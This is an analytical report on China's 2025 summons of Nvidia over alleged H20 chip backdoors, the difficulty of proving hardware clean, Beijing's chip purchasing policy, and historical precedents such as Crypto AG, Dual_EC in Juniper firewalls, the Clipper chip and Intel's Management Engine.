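Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within US export limits, and Chinese companies had been buying it since late 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the sales. Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* reports that Nvidia wrote down $4.5 billion of unsold H20s in May, and that China had supplied about 13% of Nvidia's revenue the year before. In July the administration reversed the ban, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced the news while visiting Beijing. Tang's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (2025) reports that Nvidia then expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s in China.

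Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal by telling CNBC that the aim was to keep China "addicted" to US technology. He and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also called the H20 a "fourth-generation" chip and suggested that selling it would slow Huawei's growth. According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), Chinese scepticism about the H20 rose sharply after these remarks.

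On 21 July the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned on the messaging app WeChat that foreign manufacturers might have built backdoors into chips, smart devices or software. It suggested that people in key confidential posts use Chinese-made chips and operating systems. Two days later, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended exploring location verification. Nvidia's summons came the following week.

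### What the regulator alleged

In a short statement translated by Geopolitechs, the CAC said that Nvidia's chips had serious security problems. It said that US lawmakers had called for "tracking and location" features on exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were "already mature". It cited China's Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law, and required Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting materials. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) gives the same account. The CAC did not name the experts or identify any suspicious circuit, firmware version or message.

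The regulator said the technology was mature, which is a claim about what Nvidia could do. It only asked about a backdoor, which would be something Nvidia had already done, but many people took the statement as a direct accusation. The security expert Bruce Schneier, for example, wrote in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) that China had accused Nvidia of inserting a backdoor.

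The claim about capability was partly right. The prototype location checks on the H100 and Foster's later account of his talks with Nvidia both suggest that tracking was feasible. The claim about remote shutdown has less support, because Foster's start-up lock and the renewable licences were proposals for future chips, and nobody had found either function in an H20.

Each of the three laws allows officials to summon a company when they find a significant risk, and a summons is not a penalty in Chinese law. Geopolitechs estimated the largest likely fine for Nvidia at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been much more serious. The CAC opened one into Micron, an American maker of memory chips, on 31 March 2023 and failed the company seven weeks later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and many other Chinese companies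 became wary of buying them.

Nvidia replied on the day of the summons that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". The next day a social media account of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded "convincing security proofs", as Reuters reported in *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*.

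Nvidia made its fullest statement in August, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. Reber argued against American advocates of built-in controls at least as much as against Beijing's suspicions. He called a hardwired kill switch a permanent flaw that the owner could not control and that hackers would exploit, and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. But he approved of monitoring software that customers know about and agree to use.

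Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia announced four months later, fit that description while it was optional. It fits less well now that Nvidia plans to require foreign neoclouds to install it, since a company that would lose its supplier by refusing has little choice. The program is still not a backdoor, because the customer knows about it. For the same reason, Nvidia could add a disclosed location check to its firmware without contradicting its denial.

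In his post, Reber recommended independent validation as part of good security practice but cited no outside examination of the H20, so buyers had to rely on Nvidia's own assurances.

### Whether anyone published evidence

Neither the CAC's statement nor the state media commentaries that followed gave any technical evidence. In August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, alleged that a hardware backdoor could allow remote shutdown. According to *China Knocks Nvidia H20 GPUs As Unsafe, Not Advanced*, the account also complained that the chip was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly, which made its article read more like an argument for buying something else. Paul Triolo, a Chinese technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, was sceptical of the backdoor claim because the CAC had given so little detail.

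China was well placed to look for evidence. Its companies had owned H20s for more than a year and a half, and state laboratories could have taken some apart or recorded their network traffic without Nvidia's help. One unexplained message to an outside server would have been strong evidence for the charge. The lack of any published finding is some evidence against an active tracking function in the H20. It is not conclusive, because an intelligence agency that found a backdoor might keep the discovery secret, and a dormant backdoor would send no messages.

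### Why nobody can prove that a finished chip is clean

The *People's Daily* account asked for something no chipmaker could have provided. A well-designed backdoor does nothing until a particular input activates it. Suppose a designer made a chip shut down on receiving one secret 128-bit number. There are 2¹²⁸ possible numbers, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a tester trying a billion per second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

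Such a circuit would also be tiny. Chips in Nvidia's Hopper family, to which the H20 belongs, have about 80 billion transistors, and a circuit that recognises one 128-bit number needs perhaps a few thousand, less than a ten-millionth of the total. An inspection that found nothing would not stay valid for long, because Nvidia signs the firmware and can change what the chip does with the next update.

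An inspector could start with source review, reading the firmware's source code and the files in which engineers describe the circuits. This is the best way to learn what the designers intended, and it might reveal an undocumented command or an accidental flaw. With Nvidia's build tools, the inspector could also compile the firmware and check that the result matches the version on the chip bit for bit. Nobody can check the silicon against its source files in this way. TSMC manufactures the chips in Taiwan from files that went through many more steps after the engineers wrote their code, and an inspector in Beijing cannot confirm that the factory used the design under review.

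Nvidia would also have strong reasons to refuse to share its design files. They are among its most valuable trade secrets, the Chinese government is supporting its competitors, and US export rules restrict the transfer of such technology to China. A state inspector who found an accidental flaw might also conceal it so that an intelligence agency could use it elsewhere.

A teardown needs less cooperation. Technicians open a chip, strip it layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. They could fairly easily find crude additions, such as a radio transmitter or an unexplained component on the circuit board. To find changes inside the silicon, they would need Nvidia's design for comparison or would have to work out for themselves what billions of transistors do. A manufacturer can also sabotage a transistor by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, which barely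 alters the visible layout. Teardown destroys the chip, so a defence ministry would have to assume that the chips it used were the same as the one it took apart.

Traffic monitoring covers all the chips at once. Engineers record everything the servers send and receive, and look for messages they cannot attribute to the owner's software. This can catch a chip that regularly reports its location, but it cannot find a backdoor that is waiting for a command, and it may miss one that hides its messages inside ordinary encrypted traffic.

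An authorised reporting function would make it harder for a chip's owner to detect leaks. If the chip is not supposed to send messages, the owner can treat any outgoing message as suspicious. Once the owner permits signed replies to a landmark server, a compromised chip could hide information in them. Many signature schemes use a fresh random number for each signature, and the chip could select numbers that encode a few secret bits. Schemes that allow only one valid signature for each message would prevent this, but the chip could still encode information in the timing of its replies.

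A careful owner may therefore be better off controlling the chip's surroundings than examining the chip. An air gap works regardless of what the chip contains, except against a hidden timer or a trigger concealed in data that staff bring into the building.

### The trackers in server shipments

Two weeks after the summons, Reuters published an investigation that gave Beijing a better example of covert American tracking than the H20. The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025) carries the Reuters report, in which two people with direct knowledge said US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers might divert to China. Five people in the server supply chain knew of trackers in shipments from Dell and Super Micro, whose servers contain Nvidia and AMD chips.

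The trackers were usually in the packaging. Two of these people described a 2024 Dell shipment with large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden inside the packaging and the servers. Another person had seen images and videos of resellers removing trackers, some about the size of a smartphone. Reuters could not establish how often the authorities used the method or when they had started. Dell said it was not aware of any such government initiative, Super Micro declined to comment on one, and Nvidia said it did not install secret tracking devices in its products.

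These trackers were separate devices, not connected to the chip's firmware or its root of trust. American agents had little reason to put them in licensed H20 shipments, since those chips were supposed to go to China. The report therefore did not support the CAC's allegation about the H20, but it did show that the US government was willing to hide tracking equipment in commercial servers without telling the buyer. Nvidia cannot vouch for what happens to a server after it leaves the factory, when the chips may already be in another company's product.

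Staff at a classified site are more likely to find such a tracker than a few thousand extra transistors, because they can open the equipment, compare it with other units and scan for radio signals before installing it.

In a commentary for China's state news agency Xinhua, *America turns chip trade into a surveillance game* (2025), Zeng quickly linked the trackers, the Chip Security Act and the H20 summons as parts of one American surveillance effort. Zeng quoted Reber's remark about the parking brake with approval, so Chinese state media was now citing Nvidia to criticize Washington. The commentary also warned that Cotton's bill could allow chips to be disabled remotely without the user's consent, although the only mechanism the bill required outright was location verification.

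### Limits on government and commercial buyers

Beijing's next known step was to send private notices discouraging a range of companies from using the H20, as Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August. The guidance was strongest against use in government or national-security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. Reuters later described H20 sales as effectively blocked from about August, and Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen to zero.

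In November 2025 the government went further and required new data centre projects with any state funding to use only AI chips made in China, according to two sources cited in the Reuters report *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025). Regulators ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and said they would decide on projects further along case by case. The guidance covered the H20 and the more powerful H200 and B200, which US rules then barred from China but which buyers could find on the grey market.

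*Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, describes a broader order covering all state-funded data centres. Reuters' sources described guidance for new projects and did not know whether it applied nationwide. Even this narrower guidance could affect many commercial companies, because most Chinese data centres have received some state money. One private developer had already suspended a project that was going to use Nvidia chips in a north-western province.

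Chinese officials also discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200 after Washington agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy it. In early January they asked some technology companies to halt their orders, as Nusca reported in *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (2026). The following week, according to Reuters, customs authorities told their agents that the chip was not permitted to enter China, and officials told companies not to buy it unless necessary. The officials gave no reasons, and one person they had briefed called it "basically a ban for now".

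About two weeks later, Beijing approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026). Officials had discussed requiring buyers of foreign chips to also buy a quota of Chinese ones. The Decoder's *China greenlights 400,000 Nvidia H200 chip imports for tech giants* cites a source who said the conditions were too restrictive and customers had not yet turned their approvals into orders.

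The table separates these measures by buyer.

| Measure | Government and military work | Commercial buyers |
|---|---|---|
| State security ministry's advice, July 2025 | Suggests Chinese chips and operating systems for key confidential posts | General warning about foreign products |
| Notices about the H20, August 2025 | Strongest discouragement, including for private contractors | Discouragement |
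| Data-centre guidance, November 2025 | Chinese AI chips only, in new projects with state funds | The same rule if the project has any state funds |
| H200 approvals, January 2026 | No reported approvals | More than 400,000 chips for three companies, with conditions |

Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026) reported in February that US officials also wanted to keep the Chinese military from gaining access to H200s, through checks on customers, and that Nvidia had not accepted the terms as drafted. Both governments were thus prepared to let Chinese internet companies use the chip, but did not want the Chinese military to use it.

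According to Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), Nvidia eventually sent $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, but had stopped shipping them by 17 November. At the H200 price of about $27,000 reported by Reuters, that sum would buy roughly 90,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number approved in January.

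Beijing's public response to the US defence bill has been mostly about trade. In July 2026 Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, rejected "negative content about China" in the draft and accused the United States of politicising commerce and hindering Chinese companies. The statement, as Chow quotes it, does not mention backdoors or tracking. Liu was responding to three measures, two of which mainly restrict sales, so the omission may not mean much.

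Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that Scott's approval in December was the last the sponsors needed to add the three measures.

Chinese officials used stronger language in November about a separate US rule on remote access to advanced chips. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry's complaint, and Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

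### The Chinese military's use of Nvidia chips

Public evidence about the military's own chips is indirect and comes mainly from universities with military ties. *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) reported in November 2026 that a university close to the People's Liberation Army had bought H200s the month before. *Chinese university on US blacklist bought Nvidia H200 AI chips* (lasereye, 2026), a reposted summary of the Reuters findings, identifies the buyer as Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites. The university paid a local supplier 874,700 yuan, or about $123,000, for two chips. That is more than twice the usual price per chip, which suggests that H200s were hard for such a buyer to obtain.

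A week later CNN found that at least six Chinese universities on the US blacklist had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years. Two of them, both known for military ties, had reported purchases within the previous few months, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026).

Two chips are enough for laboratory experiments but not for training a large model. Northwestern Polytechnical's rented capacity may matter more. In 2026 the university signed five contracts with Chinese companies for access to H200s and other advanced Nvidia processors. Location verification would not detect this kind of use, because researchers with military ties can use the chips over a network while the chips stay in a commercial data centre where their licence allows them to be.

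These purchases show that some Chinese institutions doing military research want Nvidia chips despite the official warnings. They reveal much less about secret facilities, because reporters found them in procurement records, and a site that hides its existence is unlikely to publish its orders. Universities may also accept a risk of backdoors in research they intend to publish that a military command would not accept in its operations.

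### Security, domestic industry and bargaining

China's treatment of government work is consistent with a real fear of American control. The state security ministry issued its warning before the summons, and the August notices were strictest where a leak or shutdown would do the most damage. Chen (2025), in *For Nvidia*, cites sources close to the CAC who said it worried that the United States might one day threaten China by disabling Nvidia chips remotely. That would explain why the regulator summoned Nvidia without evidence about the H20. American lawmakers were openly discussing new chip controls, and Nvidia could deliver at least some of them in a firmware update.

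Security does not explain why Beijing discouraged the H20 and then approved hundreds of thousands of H200s. Both chips belong to the Hopper family and depend on Nvidia's keys and firmware. A Chinese official who feared a kill switch should have worried at least as much about the H200, which is about six times as powerful and would probably do more important work. Nvidia had also announced Fleet Intelligence by January 2026, which should have added to the worry. The unpublished conditions of the approvals may include security requirements, but the reported ones concern purchases of Chinese chips.

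Support for domestic chipmakers explains the difference better. Huawei already had products to rival the H20, so keeping it out created customers for Huawei with little loss of performance. No Chinese company could match the H200, and a complete ban on it would have held back the internet companies that compete with American AI developers. The data-centre guidance and the proposed purchase quotas also fit this explanation. It explains the wording of the summons less well, because Beijing could have favoured Huawei without alleging a backdoor. The allegation may still have helped persuade private companies to switch, since they had been reluctant to give up Nvidia's software.

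Bargaining best explains the timing. The CAC acted a few days after trade talks in Stockholm. Beijing held up the H200 and then approved it during a visit by Huang, with President Trump due in Beijing in April. Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group told Reuters that Beijing was testing what larger concessions it could win on US technology controls. China could also put pressure on Nvidia through an antitrust investigation it had opened in December 2024, according to TMTPost's *Nvidia Denies Backdoors in H20 AI Chips*.

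The *People's Daily* attack also looks like a pressure tactic. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, found that it never appeared in print, although many news organisations treated it as a formal commentary in the party's newspaper. A young editor had posted it on WeChat in a chatty style meant to spread online. Beijing could therefore alarm Nvidia without committing its leaders to a position.

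But the bargaining explanation is hard to disprove, since an analyst can call a ban a threat and an approval a concession. It also fits the November 2025 guidance poorly. Officials issued that guidance during a pause in the trade dispute, around the time of a meeting between Xi Jinping and Trump, and did not announce it, so it would have had little value as a threat. Chen read the summons mainly as a political signal to a domestic audience and expected H20 sales to remain strong, but they collapsed within months.

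Beijing's motives probably varied with the buyer. For internet companies, it seems to have balanced their need for computing power against its support for Huawei, and timed its decisions with the trade talks in mind. For military and government work, security officials and industrial planners both wanted Chinese chips. No American concession so far appears to have changed that policy, and a technical assurance from Nvidia would address only the security officials' concern. Verification at a secret Chinese military site would therefore probably have to work on chips that China designed and made. Neither the Chip Security Act nor Nvidia's tracking software covers those chips.

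## Crypto AG, Dual_EC and the Clipper chip: access built into security products

Nobody has published evidence of a backdoor in Nvidia's H20, but Beijing had historical grounds for suspicion. From 1970 to 2018 the CIA secretly owned all or part of Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed Dual_EC, a random number generator that may have contained a hidden key. In 1993 the US government openly offered the public the Clipper chip, an encryption chip to which it would hold the keys. This history justifies a good deal of fear about foreign security equipment, but it is weaker evidence against location checks, which the buyer would know about and which are not meant to read any data.

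### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, based near Zug, made machines that governments used to encrypt diplomatic and military messages. Dover and Aldrich, in *Cryptography and the Global South*, trace the company's relationship with the United States to a dinner in Washington in 1951. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed with the NSA pioneer William Friedman to sell his best models only to countries that Washington approved. Other customers would get older, weaker machines, and the United States would compensate Hagelin for lost sales, initially with up to $700,000.

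Miller (2020) reported in *‘The intelligence coup of the century’* that the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought Crypto AG in 1970 for about $5.75 million and split the cost equally. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the new owners behind shell companies and shares that named no holder. Only one member of the company's board knew the CIA was involved.

The machines produced weaker ciphers than the buyers expected, sometimes with shorter keys. Early accounts often claimed that the machines secretly gave away their keys, but Dover and Aldrich say this is untrue. Each bit removed from a key halves the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so cutting the effective key from 80 bits to 40 would make the search about a trillion times shorter. The agencies still had to intercept and break each message, but they knew exactly how the machines worked and had far better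 computers than most customers. A buyer who monitored a machine's traffic would have found nothing wrong, because the machine sent only the messages its owner meant to send.

More than 120 countries bought the company's equipment, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. According to the documents Miller obtained, messages encrypted with it made up roughly 40% of the foreign government messages the NSA decoded at times in the 1980s. The Soviet Union and China never bought any because they suspected the company had Western ties.

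The CIA's targets included American allies in NATO, among them Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey. According to *Maximator* (Jacobs, 2020), when Turkey wanted new encryption machines for its internal messages, the Americans and the Germans could not agree on whether to sell it weakened ones, so the United States went to the Dutch company Philips. Philips already made a secure machine, the Aroflex, which Turkey used to communicate with its NATO partners. At the Americans' request, Philips built a weakened version for Turkey's internal messages.

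### How the access spread and came to light

Access spread beyond the CIA and the BND. Jacobs reports that the BND passed details of the weakened algorithms to Denmark, France, Sweden and the Netherlands through a secret intelligence alliance called Maximator. An internal BND document also lists Britain and Israel among those who knew. According to the document, these countries learned how the ciphers worked but not who owned the company.

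Argentina suffered most visibly from this sharing. Its navy and diplomats were using Crypto AG machines when it went to war with Britain over the Falkland Islands in 1982. A Dutch source who was directly involved told Jacobs that a specialist from the Netherlands went to Britain to explain how the machines worked. A BND officer believed that the British had the method from the Americans. Both accounts may be true. In either case, Britain could read Argentina's messages because two other governments had weakened the machines years earlier. According to Dover and Aldrich, Argentine officials had probably suspected that the Americans could read their traffic but worried more about Chile reading it, and this proved a mistake once the information reached London.

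The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the Swiss parliament's committee for overseeing the intelligence services, investigated after the story broke. Its report *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) found that Swiss intelligence had known since autumn 1993 that foreign agencies owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak devices. The service let the exports continue and collected technical details and customer lists so that it could break the ciphers too. It later secured this knowledge with American consent. Philippe Bauer, a member of the committee, called the eavesdropping a service to the country, according to Swissinfo.

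The secret had been leaking for decades before 2020. The American journalist James Bamford published the outline of Hagelin's agreement in the early 1980s. In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who did not know his products were weak, and held him for nine months. After his release he told journalists his suspicions. By 1996 Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia had cancelled or suspended contracts. The BND had already left, fearing exposure, but the CIA bought its share and continued the operation until it sold the company's assets in 2018.

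In February 2020, the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and Swiss television reported the full story, based on a leaked 96-page CIA history and a parallel German account. The evidence is unusually good for an intelligence operation. US and German officials did not dispute the documents, and the Swiss committee, which obtained its own copy of the CIA history, judged it authentic despite its mistakes about Switzerland.

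Customers who complained about weak ciphers got little help. Argentina repeatedly summoned Crypto AG's engineers, but the NSA and the BND approved the engineers' repairs. In 1977 the company dismissed an engineer who had gone to Damascus and actually fixed Syria's machines. A ministry that relies on the supplier's staff to certify equipment can therefore learn very little about whether that equipment is safe.

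The Swiss government, by contrast, apparently never received weak devices from Crypto AG. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation says it mattered that Swiss officials could test the equipment or even influence its design, which is possible only if the supplier develops and makes it in Switzerland. It concluded that the government could not responsibly buy encryption from foreign suppliers. In 2025, China's state security ministry gave similar advice about chips for confidential posts.

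### Dual_EC and Juniper's firewalls

Crypto AG's owners had to weaken a cipher. Compromising a random number generator is a subtler way to gain access, and it works because all encryption depends on numbers that an eavesdropper cannot guess. A computer usually makes these numbers by expanding a small secret value, the generator's internal state, into a long stream. Anyone who learns the state can predict the rest of the stream, including the keys the computer will use.

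Dual_EC is a random number generator that the NSA designed and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, published as a standard in 2006. It uses two public constants, P and Q. Whoever chooses them can do so in a way that yields a third number linking the two, and can keep that number secret. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed in 2007 that an eavesdropper who has the number can work out the generator's state from a single output. Without the number, the generator is secure as far as anyone publicly knows. Calculating the number from P and Q is infeasible, so an outsider who examines them cannot tell whether anyone has it.

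The NSA supplied the standard's Q and has never explained how it chose that value. In September 2013 the New York Times, using documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, strongly implied that the agency had designed the generator to be breakable. NIST then withdrew its recommendation. These facts are strong circumstantial evidence of an NSA backdoor, though nobody outside the agency has produced the secret number.

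*Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs what happened when Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, put Dual_EC into a real product. In October 2008 Juniper added it to ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls, which also encrypt traffic between distant offices. Juniper used its own Q and has not said how it generated it. The company later said that a second generator scrambled Dual_EC's output before use, but because of a programming error, the devices always skipped that step.

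The same release lengthened a random number that the firewall sends openly when it sets up a connection, from 20 bytes to 32, which happened to expose enough of the output for an attack. An eavesdropper would see 30 of the 32 bytes needed and would have to guess only the other two, which leaves 65,536 possibilities. Anyone who also knew the secret number behind Juniper's Q could read some of its customers' traffic, though it is possible that nobody knew it.

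In 2012 somebody who had gained access to Juniper's source code replaced Q with a different constant. The change altered only one coordinate of Q and the expected answer to a self-test, but it locked out anyone who had known the old secret number. Juniper distributed the new constant to its customers in official software releases for more than three years. The output still looked random, so no test of a firewall's behaviour would have revealed the change. Juniper found it during an internal code review and announced it in December 2015.

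To confirm that the attack worked, Checkoway and colleagues bought one of the firewalls and installed a constant whose secret number they knew. They set up three kinds of encrypted connection and decrypted each one from its own recorded traffic. Their test shows what the intruder could have done, but not whose messages the intruder read. They also could not identify the intruder, so it remains unproven that one state took over another's access.

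Federal agencies used the product, so the victims could have included the United States. An accredited laboratory had certified ScreenOS under a federal security standard without noticing that the second generator never ran. Juniper's first repair after the discovery restored its original Q but left Dual_EC in place. The company promised to remove Dual_EC only after the press reported the researchers' results.

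### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. AT&T had been planning to sell a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls, and the government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed an alternative with strong encryption that the police could still undo. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes how it worked and how it failed. Matt Blaze was a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories when Clipper was announced.

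Each Clipper chip held a unique key, and two government agencies, NIST and the Treasury Department, each held half of a copy, so neither could decrypt a call alone. At the start of each call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key. The chip encrypted a copy of the temporary key with its unique key and sent it along the line in a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, together with the chip's 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum. The chip encrypted the whole block with a key common to every Clipper device. Police with legal authorisation could record the call, read the serial number, collect the two halves of the unique key and recover the temporary key.

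The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a valid block, so users could not leave the block out. In 1994 Blaze found that this check was weak. The 16-bit checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try false blocks until one passed, then use the NSA's strong cipher without giving the police access. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* replied that the method did not expose anyone's messages and that 28 minutes of searching was far too slow for a telephone call. Both points were correct, though the delay mattered less for email and stored files. Similarly, a reporting mechanism used for verification can fail the verifier without making the host any less secure.

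Buyers showed little interest even before the flaw became public. Only AT&T ever made a full product with the chip, and the product cost more than $1,000 while software could increasingly encrypt data almost for free. US law treated strong encryption as a munition, so the government promised easier exports to manufacturers that used the chip, but this did not attract other companies. A foreign buyer would have had to trust a secret NSA cipher and leave both halves of every key with US agencies, with no role for its own courts. Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without the flaw, because of its cost and the danger of keeping everyone's keys in one database.

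NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) made the Clipper chip's technology voluntary and limited it to unclassified information. Agencies that already had equipment for classified data could use that equipment for unclassified data too, so they did not need Clipper at all.

### The Pentagon's Fortezza cards

The US military adopted Fortezza, a card built by the NSA that combined the Clipper chip's functions with digital signatures. Users inserted the card, which was about the size of a credit card, into a computer to encrypt email and prove who they were. Nextgov's *NSA to declassify two security algorithms* (1998) reports that the Pentagon planned to use Fortezza encryption on 2 million computers as part of its $1 billion Defense Message System.

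The early cards had the same kind of government access as Clipper. Nextgov's *DOD sinks the Clipper* (1997) explains that manufacturing split each card's private key between NIST and the Treasury, and that investigators with a court's permission could decrypt a user's files without the user knowing. The Pentagon had therefore accepted a mechanism that let other agencies secretly read some of its communications. But those agencies belonged to the same government, and cards for classified traffic used a separate set of algorithms.

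In February 1997 the Pentagon decided to remove the secret access from the cards, in line with a new White House policy favouring "key recovery", in which the user's own organisation keeps the spare key and investigators have to ask for it. Sources told Nextgov that the Pentagon also wanted to make the cards more attractive to civilian agencies, which disliked the secret access. There is no sign that a security breach or fear of foreign spies played any part. But for military users, the change replaced access that outsiders could use secretly with access that the military itself controlled. By June 1999 at least one version of the card could suppress the access field.

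The Pentagon found it too expensive to give every user a card and a reader, so in June 1998 the NSA declassified the card's two algorithms to let companies implement them in software. According to the Department of Defense's *Encryption Formulas Declassified* (1998), the NSA had never before declassified such information and made it commercially available.

### Who held the keys and who else gained access

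| | Crypto AG | Dual_EC in Juniper's firewalls | Clipper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew of the access | The CIA, the BND, a few company insiders and partner agencies | Researchers knew from 2007 that it was possible, but customers did not know Juniper's product was vulnerable | Everyone |
| Who held the secret | The CIA and the BND, which knew the weaknesses | Unknown, perhaps nobody at first | NIST and the Treasury, half each |
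| Who else gained access | At least Britain, Denmark, France, Israel, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland | An unknown intruder from 2012 | No known outsider |

Secrecy did not keep the access exclusive. Access to Crypto AG's machines spread mainly because the company's owners chose to share it, which better engineering would not have prevented. Intruders took over the access built into Juniper's products. No Clipper key is known to have been stolen, but so few people used the chip that this is weak evidence about how safe a large database of keys would have been.

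### Whether the comparison fits a location check

Supporters of location verification can fairly argue that it is a different kind of function from the access built into Clipper and Dual_EC. A Clipper key or Dual_EC's secret number lets its holder read messages, so stealing Clipper's database would have exposed the calls of every user whose traffic the thief could intercept. A chip's reply to a landmark server is only a signed random number, and the public key that checks it cannot decrypt anything. A thief who stole all of a landmark operator's records would learn roughly where the chips are, which could be serious for a secret site, but could not use those records to read the work done there.

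This argument covers only what an honest reply contains. To send the reply, the chip also needs code that accepts messages from outside and a network path for answering them. A mistake in that code could let an attacker do much more than measure a distance. The Juniper case shows a more specific danger, which is that an intruder could take over access that already exists. Checkoway and colleagues point out that this may require changing only a constant, whereas adding secret access to an ordinary program usually takes extensive changes, which someone may notice. Similarly, a program that already collects readings from a data centre and sends them to its supplier might need little more than a new address to send them to someone else.

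A weak random number generator could expose the private key that a chip uses to sign its replies. In many signature schemes, anyone who learns the random number used to make a signature can calculate the private key. If a chip drew those numbers from a generator like Dual_EC and also sent some of the generator's raw output openly, the holder of the spare key could predict the next number. The attacker could then impersonate the chip to the verifier and to customers deciding whether to trust it with confidential data. Engineers can avoid this by deriving the number from the message and the private key, but the owner would need a way to confirm that they had.

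The risk a location check adds depends on what the site already allows. Juniper's customers received the altered constant in ordinary official updates, and a foreign buyer of Nvidia chips depends on such updates whether or not they include a location check. At a commercial data centre that is already online, a small and well-reviewed function might add only slightly to that risk. The same function would add far more at an air-gapped military site, which would have to open a connection it does not otherwise have. Checkoway and colleagues think that anyone who proposes new built-in access should have to prove that nobody can subvert it as the intruder did with ScreenOS. They were writing about access to encrypted messages, and their standard may be too strict for a commercial location check, but it seems about right for a secret military site.

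The host also has to consider who else might receive a truthful report. Argentina may have been willing to let the United States read its messages, but it had no say when other governments gave Britain the method for reading them. A ministry that lets the US Commerce Department record where its chips are would face a similar problem if the United States shared the register with an ally the ministry does not trust.

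## Security processors in the Pentagon's and Beijing's own computers

The Pentagon buys computers that contain a chip for remote attestation, and China has developed its own chip for the same purpose. So neither government objects to attestation itself. But in these systems each state checks its own machines, whereas an export rule or an AI agreement would have an outsider check them. The two governments' purchases show which security functions they want when they can choose freely and which they try to remove.

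### Intel's Management Engine

Most computers with Intel processors contain a second, much smaller processor called the Management Engine, which has its own operating system. It starts the main processor and manages power, and on many business machines it lets technicians repair the computer over the network. Positive Technologies' *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode* explains that the engine is part of the chip that carries almost all communication between the main processor and other devices, so it can reach nearly all the data on the computer. Owners cannot fully inspect it, because Intel keeps the source code secret and compresses the firmware in a way outsiders could not at first decode.

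Owners could not delete the engine either, because a computer would not start without valid firmware for it. Volunteers wrote a program that removes most of the code, but the computer might then shut down after about 30 minutes. Interest in removing the engine grew in 2017, after the discovery of a flaw, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, in its remote-management software.

That August, Dmitry Sklyarov, Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy of Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, found an undocumented Intel setting. They had already worked out how to decompress the firmware. They then looked through software that Intel gives to motherboard makers, which is easy to find online. One file contained a field with the comment "High Assurance Platform (HAP) enable", and they searched the web and linked the name to an NSA programme for trusted computers. When they changed this bit, the engine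 stopped responding to commands.

Normally a start-up program in the engine prepares the hardware and then launches the engine's other programs. With the bit set, it still prepares the hardware but then waits in a loop until the computer restarts or shuts down. To check this, the researchers removed important parts of the engine's firmware and set the bit, and the engine did not crash. They also found no code that could take it out of this mode. But they could not read the engine's permanent memory, so they relied on what they believed was a near-identical copy in pre-release firmware.

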